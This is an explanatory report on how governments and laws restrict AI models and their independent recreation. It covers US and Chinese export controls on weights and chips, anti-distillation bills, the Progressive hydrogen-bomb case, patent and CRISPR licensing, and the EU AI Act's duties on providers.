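A developer that sues a rival usually has to show how the rival got its model. A government can avoid that problem by requiring a licence before anyone exports a model's weights or the chips needed to train a model. The United States has tried both. It dropped its control on weights in 2025, two days before companies had to comply, but has since tightened its controls on chips.

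### The weights rule of January 2025

In the Biden administration's last days, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. It would take 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 116 days to perform that many.

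Anyone sending such weights abroad needed a licence unless an exception applied. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, the bureau would normally approve exports to 18 allies and partners, such as Japan and Germany, and refuse them elsewhere. American and allied companies could store their weights in most other countries without a licence if they met security standards.

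BIS said it chose to control weights because a model's basic design and code are often public, and reverse engineering them can be much easier than training new weights. It also said that a thief can copy a file of weights and send it anywhere at once. The rule therefore controlled transfers of weights abroad, as well as the chips that could produce new weights, but it added no control on general knowledge of how to build a model.

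The rule also added no restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface. It did not stop a foreign company that couldn't import the weights from sending the model questions and training its own model on the answers.

The rule also covered some models that nobody had copied. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), extended to weights that a company trained abroad on chips subject to American export controls. Suppose a French developer had gathered its own data and trained a very large model in France on Nvidia chips. It would have needed an American licence to give the weights to a Brazilian company, and BIS would probably have refused. Creating the model independently would not have exempted the developer, because American jurisdiction was based on the chips.

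### What the exemptions conceded

The French developer could have avoided the licence by publishing its weights for everyone, including the Brazilian company. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the most advanced open one, even if its training had passed the 10²⁶ threshold.

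The first exemption makes sense because an export licence can't do much about a file that anyone may download. The second covers closed models, whose weights may still be secret, but keeping such a model from a foreign army achieves very little if the army can download a better one for free. With this exemption, BIS in effect accepted that a control on one model stops being useful once people can get an equally capable model elsewhere.

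The exemption would have limited how long the control lasted. If open-weight models had kept trailing the best closed ones by three months to a year, as Epoch AI estimated, a new closed model would typically have come off the controlled list within a year of its release. As the bureau described it, the exemption applied wherever the open model came from, so a Chinese developer could have freed an American model from the control by publishing a stronger open one.

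The concession covered only models that anyone could download. If a Chinese company had built an equally good model and kept the weights to itself, the American model would have remained subject to the control. That was reasonable because other foreign buyers still couldn't have obtained the Chinese weights, although the control would no longer have kept the capability from the Chinese company.

The Trump administration gave other reasons for dropping the rule. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), published on May 13, the department objected to the burden on American companies and to treating dozens of countries as second-tier partners. It told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, which companies would have had to follow from May 15. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In August 2026,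 eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* still showed a section that referred to 4E091 weights.

### An order about who may use a model

The January rule had let foreigners use American models as long as the weights stayed under control. On June 12, 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models.

The models were Claude Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use, and Claude Fable 5, a more limited version that Anthropic had released widely that week. In *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, Chen (2026) reports that the order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Online services rarely know their customers' citizenship, which may be why Anthropic did not try to exclude only foreigners.

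AP reported in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) that, according to the company, the order didn't specify the government's security concerns. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in a statute. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities.

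The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic's customers got the models back the next day, less than three weeks after losing them.

This control applied to a service and its users, even if no weights crossed a border. It was much narrower than the January rule because it named two models from one company. While it lasted, a foreign company could not distil either model through Anthropic's service, but it could still use another developer's model or train its own.

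The government could give similar orders to other American developers. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer in China with a comparable model lacks the same reason to comply.

### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

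The draft therefore controls transfers of technology and, like the American rule of January 2025, does not restrict the service. It also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. The exemption for papers would hardly be needed if the draft covered only finished models, so it probably covers unpublished methods too. A Chinese developer might then need a licence to teach a foreign partner how it trains its models, but not to share methods it had already published.

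The draft would not affect an American company that works out the same method independently, because the company takes nothing out of China. It also would not affect a company that studies an open-weight Chinese model it has already downloaded. The effect on future open releases is less clear, since the draft offers them simplified licensing and not a complete exemption. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the government publishes a final list.

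### The American response to distillation

Controls on weights don't stop a company that needs only a model's answers, so the White House and Congress looked for separate ways to punish the distillation that American developers had complained about.

NSTM-4, the White House science adviser's memo of April 23, 2026, was mainly a statement of intent. In it, the White House promised to share information about distillation campaigns with American developers, help them coordinate their defences and work with them on best practices. It also promised to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, wording that Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* calls deliberately open-ended. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that NSTM-4 recognises legitimate uses of distillation but names no specific penalties.

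Two bills in Congress would go further. Representative Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in the House on April 15, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. On August 5, four senators from both parties introduced the BLADE Act (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026), which the Senate referred to a committee. Neither bill was known to have become law by early December 2026.

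Both proposals would have the Commerce Department identify foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks" and publish their names. The department could then put the companies on the Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to them. The president could also freeze their American property and forbid Americans to do business with them.

The bills differ in how much choice they leave the government. Under the House bill, a committee of officials would vote on each Entity List addition, and the president could decide whether to impose sanctions. The Senate bill would require both penalties unless the president certified to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest. Before the Senate bill appeared, Just Security had argued for the House approach because a government that can choose when to impose sanctions can offer to withhold them if a company stops distilling.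 The Senate bill would preserve some of that bargaining power, but the president would have to justify each waiver.

### Whom the BLADE Act would reach

The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) protects closed models owned by Americans. It defines an attack as extracting such a model's capabilities without authorisation in order to copy it or to develop, train or improve another model. The company extracting them must also have evaded access controls, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs for this purpose.

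The table applies the definition to several companies that might want what Claude can do.

| What the company does | Is it an attack? | Does the company face penalties? |
|---|---|---|
| A Beijing company uses false accounts and trains a rival on Claude's answers | Yes | Yes, unless the president waives them |
| A Canadian company does the training through an honest account, against Anthropic's terms | Yes | Yes, unless the president waives them |
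| An American company does the same | Yes | No, because the penalties apply only to foreigners |
| Another Canadian company trains on the Beijing company's open-weight model | Probably not | Probably not |
| A second Beijing company retrains from published methods and never uses Claude | No | No |

The honest Canadian company could be sanctioned for violating a clause that a court might not enforce. Its only wrong is breaking a promise, and in an ordinary lawsuit it could argue that copyright law preempts Anthropic's ban on training competitors. But the bill's test is whether the company violated the terms, and the definition doesn't require the terms to be enforceable in court.

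The company that trains on the student model has a much stronger defense, because that model is open-weight rather than closed and its developer is Chinese rather than American. The government could argue that the company was extracting Claude's capabilities indirectly, but it would still have to show that the company had evaded Anthropic's controls, used false credentials or broken Claude's terms. A company that never had a Claude account has probably done none of these.

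Sanctions on the student model's developer could still cause trouble for the model's users. Just Security notes that they would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Such a firm might need legal advice on whether downloading a free model counts as doing business with a sanctioned company. The same article cites research suggesting that distilled capabilities spread to other Chinese laboratories through open releases and published techniques, which makes them hard to contain by penalising particular companies.

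A company that trains a similar model without access to the original is outside the definition because it has extracted nothing. The bill allows the government to infer a company's purpose from circumstances such as the number of questions it asked or how closely they fit its development schedule. Evidence like Anthropic's about the timing of MiniMax's campaign would help support that inference. But the inference concerns only why a company extracted a model's capabilities, so a similar model still wouldn't prove that any extraction took place.

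The Senate bill also targets foreign resellers who knowingly provide accounts to people that a developer's location rules exclude. It exempts services that only help people in excluded countries reach the internet to express themselves freely, as some VPNs do.

### What the critics would change

Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill but thinks it also relies too heavily on terms of service. Companies write these terms for their own purposes, change them often and use them to forbid some conduct that poses little security risk. Her definition would require both intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract a model's capabilities. If the Senate adopted the same definition, the honest Canadian company would no longer face sanctions.

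She would also have the government publish a summary of its evidence against each company it names, and would protect academic research, open-source development and legitimate security testing. The evidence requirement matters because most of the public allegations come from the accused companies' competitors.

IAPS wants a stronger House bill that would restrict federal agencies' use of models made by companies that carry out attacks. The bill would also require the government to examine whether antitrust law discourages American developers from sharing information about misuse. If the government identified a company as an attacker, the bill would treat that company as having taken part in significant theft of trade secrets. The government could then sanction it under a 2022 law without anyone first proving in court that a chatbot's answers contain a trade secret.

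Neither set of amendments would extend the House bill to independent rebuilding. Maldonado says Congress should regulate the harmful conduct, not distillation itself.

### Why chip controls work differently

A company that trains its own model using published papers can avoid every restriction described so far, but it still needs chips. Chip controls can bind it even if it has copied nothing, because it can't build the model without enough chips, whether it learned the method from a paper, a former employee or a rival model's answers.

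Chip controls also have the most effect on companies that train their own models from scratch, which the other laws allow. Fine-tuning an existing model usually takes far less computing power than training an equally large one, so a company that starts from somebody else's weights needs fewer chips.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies found ways around the restrictions. According to the January 2025 rule, some had bought chips through subsidiaries in other countries. IAPS notes that DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model in China on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced. Chinese companies can also use domestic chips, as Huawei said it did for Pangu.

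Renting was another way round. A Chinese company could pay for computing time in Malaysia, for example, without importing a single chip.

### The rule on overseas data centres

The Commerce Department acted against these rentals in November 2026 with a rule that took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) said the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

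Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains when the rule requires a licence. A company needs one to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has bought the chips. Centres that were already serving them have 90 days to get a licence.

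The limit is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure that combines how fast a chip calculates with the size of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. Running nonstop at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, these chips would take about four years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that defined a controlled model in the January 2025 rule.

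The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. A Chinese company might therefore stay under it by renting smaller amounts of computing power at several unconnected sites. That would work for answering customers' questions, but less well for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training.

The control applies to the chips and their transfer, but whether a transfer needs a licence depends on the service the data centre provides and who its customers are, not on what those customers are building. A Chinese company training a model to read X-rays would face the same limit as one training a model for the army.

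The same rule formally removed the 4E091 classification. The United States thus gave up licensing finished weights while extending its control over the chips others would need to produce their own.

### Early reports of delay

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives an early indication of how these measures may affect Chinese developers. Z.AI had planned to release its next major model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not released it by November 26. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing power.

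The report relies on anonymous sources and describes two different causes of delay. One source said that better safeguards against distillation, which American developers put in place themselves, had partly caused the delay at Z.AI so far. The chip rule was only a week old when the report appeared, so its effects were still predictions. The same source thought the rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later, while Moonshot's estimate assumed a complete loss of access.

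If the account of Z.AI's delay is right, it suggests that the company had been relying on American models' answers and could not quickly replace them. It doesn't show how much of the delay the safeguards caused, because a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, the size Z.AI planned, is difficult to train on schedule even with plenty of chips and data.

On November 23, Z.AI published GLM-5.4, which it built from an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, developers short of chips can partly compensate with better methods, and chip controls will have to keep tightening to have the same effect.

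## Rules that bind independent creators: the hydrogen-bomb article, patents and AI regulation

A company with enough chips can train a model from published methods, and a rival with only copyright, contract or trade secret claims can't stop it. But some laws apply even to people who did all the work themselves. The best-known American example concerns a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb.

### An article the government tried to stop

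In 1978 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in American nuclear weapons production. Morland read public sources, interviewed people, and pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. In February 1979 the magazine sent his article to the Department of Energy to check its technical accuracy.

The department replied that the article contained *restricted data*. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines this to include all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. The definition covers data from any source, so a private citizen who works out a weapon design at home has created restricted data. This is why people call such information "born secret". The Act forbids anyone to disclose it if they have reason to believe it will be used to injure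 the United States or help a foreign nation.

The department offered to help rewrite the technical passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publishing the passages. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same information. Warren disagreed because he found concepts in the article that were vital to the bomb and not public. He also thought Morland had added something by recognising which public facts mattered and guessing correctly about the rest. Warren compared this to the work of G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

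Warren doubted that the article would enable anyone to build a bomb without a large industry and skilled scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner. Other countries might eventually succeed without it, but he thought the delay could be very important. Courts also protect a head start in trade secret cases, but only against someone who got the secret improperly, whereas Morland had to keep quiet about conclusions he had reached himself.

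### Why the government gave up

The order restrained Morland and the magazine, but other people could do the same research. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, had worked out a design from public sources without seeing Morland's article. He described it in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The government got an order against a student newspaper, but the *Madison Press Connection* published the letter on September 16. The government then dropped its case against *The Progressive*, which printed Morland's article in November.

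Scientists at a government laboratory complained that the government's own statements in the lawsuit had also tacitly confirmed that Morland's design was largely right, which readers could not have known from public sources.

Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for decisions about classified information. The precedent is weak because Warren was a trial judge making a preliminary ruling, which no appeals court reviewed. He also relied on his finding that parts of the article were not public, so he did not decide whether the government can suppress an article containing only public facts.

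Congress could try to make unpublished AI training methods born secret as well. An engineer who rediscovered such a method could then not use independent creation as a defence. But the government would have to deal with far more people like Hansen, many of them outside the United States. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb in 1979, a quarter of a century after the first test, whereas several teams reproduced parts of DeepSeek's work on reasoning models within weeks.

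### Patents and the independent inventor

Patents are a more ordinary way to restrict independent creators. They bind even an inventor who had never heard of the patent.

American patent law has a narrow defence for companies that were already using an invention commercially. Suppose Cedar applies for a patent on a training method in June 2025, and its rival Dogwood has secretly used the same method in its business since January 2024. Dogwood can continue because it started more than a year before Cedar applied. If it had started in January 2025, it would need Cedar's permission even though it invented the method first. Dogwood needs clear and convincing evidence of its earlier use, which is another reason to keep training records. It can't license the defence to anyone else, and the defence generally fails against patents on inventions made at universities.

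Dogwood could have avoided the problem by publishing the method before Cedar applied, because a patent is valid only if the invention is new. Published methods, like the one the Brown students used to rebuild GPT-2, are therefore usually safe from later patents by other people.

### The Broad Institute's CRISPR licences

A patent owner can also use its patent to control what others do with an invention. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, owns important patents on CRISPR, a method of editing DNA at a chosen place. The institute granted its first licence for agricultural uses to Monsanto, according to The Scientist's *Monsanto Buys Rights to CRISPR*.

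In *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, Rozen, the Broad Institute's chief business officer, explains that licensees may not make gene drives, which spread a gene rapidly through a wild species and could disrupt ecosystems. They also may not make plants produce sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year, or modify tobacco except for certain research or to manufacture other products. According to the institute's *Licensing gene editing systems*, it also does not license edits to the human germline, which children would inherit.

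These bans resemble those in a responsible-use licence for an AI model, but the Broad has more power over people who have no agreement with it. Suppose a seed company reads the published papers and makes its own CRISPR tools without contacting the institute. It has signed no contract and copied nothing, but if the patents cover its method, it infringes them whether it makes gene drives or better tomatoes. To work lawfully, it needs a licence from the Broad, and that licence includes the bans.

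The bans apply only as far as the patents do. A company can avoid them by using a gene-editing method that the patents don't cover, and once the patents expire, the bans no longer legally bind anyone who hasn't agreed to them. Academic and non-profit researchers need no written licence, so they may never sign an agreement that contains the bans.

The seed company Pioneer also controlled CRISPR patents that agricultural users needed. The Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture* describes the two organisations' agreement to license their patents together and keep the bans. Even if Pioneer had licensed its patents without the bans, a customer that also needed the Broad's patents would have had to accept the Broad's terms.

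### Could an AI developer do the same?

Google has held an American patent on the transformer, the design behind most language models, since 2019. If the patent's claims cover a rival's model, Google could in principle demand that the rival accept a list of forbidden uses. A court would have to decide whether the claims cover later versions of the design. Google is not known to have sued anyone for building a transformer.

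A developer can patent a way of achieving a capability but not the capability itself. In 1854 the U.S. Supreme Court let Samuel Morse keep his patent on the telegraph but rejected his claim to every use of electric current to print messages at a distance, whatever the machinery. By the same reasoning, a developer can't patent "answering medical questions with AI", so a rival may reach the same result by a different method.

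A patent on an AI method must also claim more than an abstract idea. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit rejected patents that applied ordinary machine learning to television scheduling. Later that year, a patent office panel looked more favourably on an application for a method of teaching a model new tasks while preserving its performance on old ones, because the method improved the model itself. A set of weights is harder to patent than a training method, and even if a developer patented one, a rival that trained its own model would have different weights.

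The developer would also have to give up secrecy. A patent application must explain the invention well enough for other engineers to use it, and the patent office usually publishes the application after 18 months. The patent lasts until 20 years after filing, a very long time in AI, but it can take years to obtain and covers only the country that grants it. Engineers elsewhere can read the application and use the method freely.

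Suppose a Chinese company uses a method patented only in the United States to train a model, then puts the weights online. American law forbids importing products made by a patented process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) the Federal Circuit held that this covers only physical goods, not information. An American who downloads the weights therefore probably doesn't infringe a patent on the training method. But running the model uses its design, so the American could infringe a patent on that design.

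US patent law gives researchers little protection from infringement claims. In *Madey v. Duke* (2002), the Federal Circuit limited the exemption for experiments to amusement, idle curiosity and purely philosophical inquiry, and held that a university's ordinary research doesn't qualify. Many European countries give more protection to people who experiment on an invention to learn about it. A developer that wanted to use patents to restrict commercial rivals without stopping American research would have to give researchers permission, as the Broad Institute does.

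Patents would be hardest to enforce against small users. If 50,000 people run an infringing model on their own computers, the patent owner can sue each of them, but a patent case can cost far more than any one of them could pay. The owner would do better to sue a company that knowingly helps them infringe, such as a website that keeps distributing the model after learning about the patent. A patent on a training method would be even harder to enforce because, as with a stolen secret, the finished model may show no sign that the method was used.

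### The EU's duties on whoever provides a model

A government doesn't need to own an invention to regulate it. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the European market under its own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this includes companies outside the EU, whether they supply the model through a download, an online service or another product. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even a model its developer never releases may fall under the Act.

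The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider of such a model must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Some of the documentation duties don't apply to open-source models, but a developer that bans commercial use of its model can't claim the exemption.

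Providers of the most capable models have further duties because the Act associates these models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the American weights rule of January 2025. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties. A provider can try to show that its model is less capable than the presumption suggests, and the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer operations if it matches the most advanced ones. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the computing threshold among the Commission's plans for the year, so the figure may change.

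Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. It then has to document only what it changed. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Suppose company A trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and other companies offer their own versions in Europe.

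| What the company does | Operations it uses | Its duties as a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes A's model | 10²⁴ | None, because it used less than a third of A's total |
| Trains A's model much further | 3 × 10²⁵ | Duties for the modified model, including those for systemic risk |
| Distils A's model into a new one | 5 × 10²⁴ | Ordinary duties, unless the Commission designates the model |
| Retrains from published methods | 4 × 10²⁵ | All duties, including those for systemic risk |

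The company that retrains from published methods has the strongest defence against a claim by A, but it has more duties under the Act than the company that fine-tunes A's weights. The Act's threshold depends on how much computing power a company used, not on whether it copied anything.

Most of these duties concern testing and documentation, so they don't replace the list of forbidden uses in a licence. But the EU also bans some uses. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes a new ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, systems sold without reasonable safeguards against it, and people who use a system to make such images. Providers had until December 2, 2026 to comply. Image-generator licences had already banned some of this conduct, but the ban also applies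 to people who never accepted a licence.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail.

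### An American licensing proposal

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further than the EU's rules. It would require government approval before anyone releases an advanced AI model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

Under such a system, a company that rebuilt an approved model would need approval for its own version if that version also counted as advanced. Proving that it had never seen the original would not exempt it. The BLADE Act, by contrast, would not restrict independent developers.

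### Free speech

A developer that wants to publish its weights could argue that requiring prior approval is a prior restraint, like the order against *The Progressive*. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption software, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a less obvious case, since hardly anyone can learn much by reading them.

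The government could reply that it is regulating a working product, not an explanation of how to make one. The Sixth Circuit accepted that code's practical function matters in deciding how much the government may regulate it. This reply is strong against a company that sells access to a chatbot, but weaker against one that publishes its weights for other researchers to study. It would not justify stopping an engineer from publishing a paper on training methods. For that, the government would need to show a danger closer to the one Warren saw in Morland's article, and explain why speeding up AI development is comparable to speeding up the spread of hydrogen bombs.

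### Developers abroad

The EU can put pressure on a foreign developer that wants European customers, but it has little power over one that does no business there. Open weights are especially hard to control because the Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, but people who have already downloaded it can keep running it.

Supporters of the Act can answer that Europe is too large a market for most leading developers to abandon. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. International rules would close more of the gap. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking an agreement despite American resistance. It also reports criticism within Europe that the Commission is enforcing its existing rules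 too slowly and with too few resources.

### Small developers and the threshold

Testing and paperwork cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, so legislators usually exempt most small developers. The first version of another American bill, the FRONTIER Act, set requirements that varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The EU relies largely on a computing-power threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Few hobbyists will reach it, since that much computing would cost about $21 million at the roughly $3 per chip-hour that Karpathy paid for his GPT-2 run, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

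But a fixed threshold becomes less accurate as the technology improves. Cheaper chips let smaller companies cross it, while distillation and better training methods let other companies build equally capable models without reaching it. The Commission can individually designate models below the threshold, but it must first find them and establish what they can do. If it lowers the threshold to cover them automatically, it will also impose the duties on more small developers whose models pose little risk.
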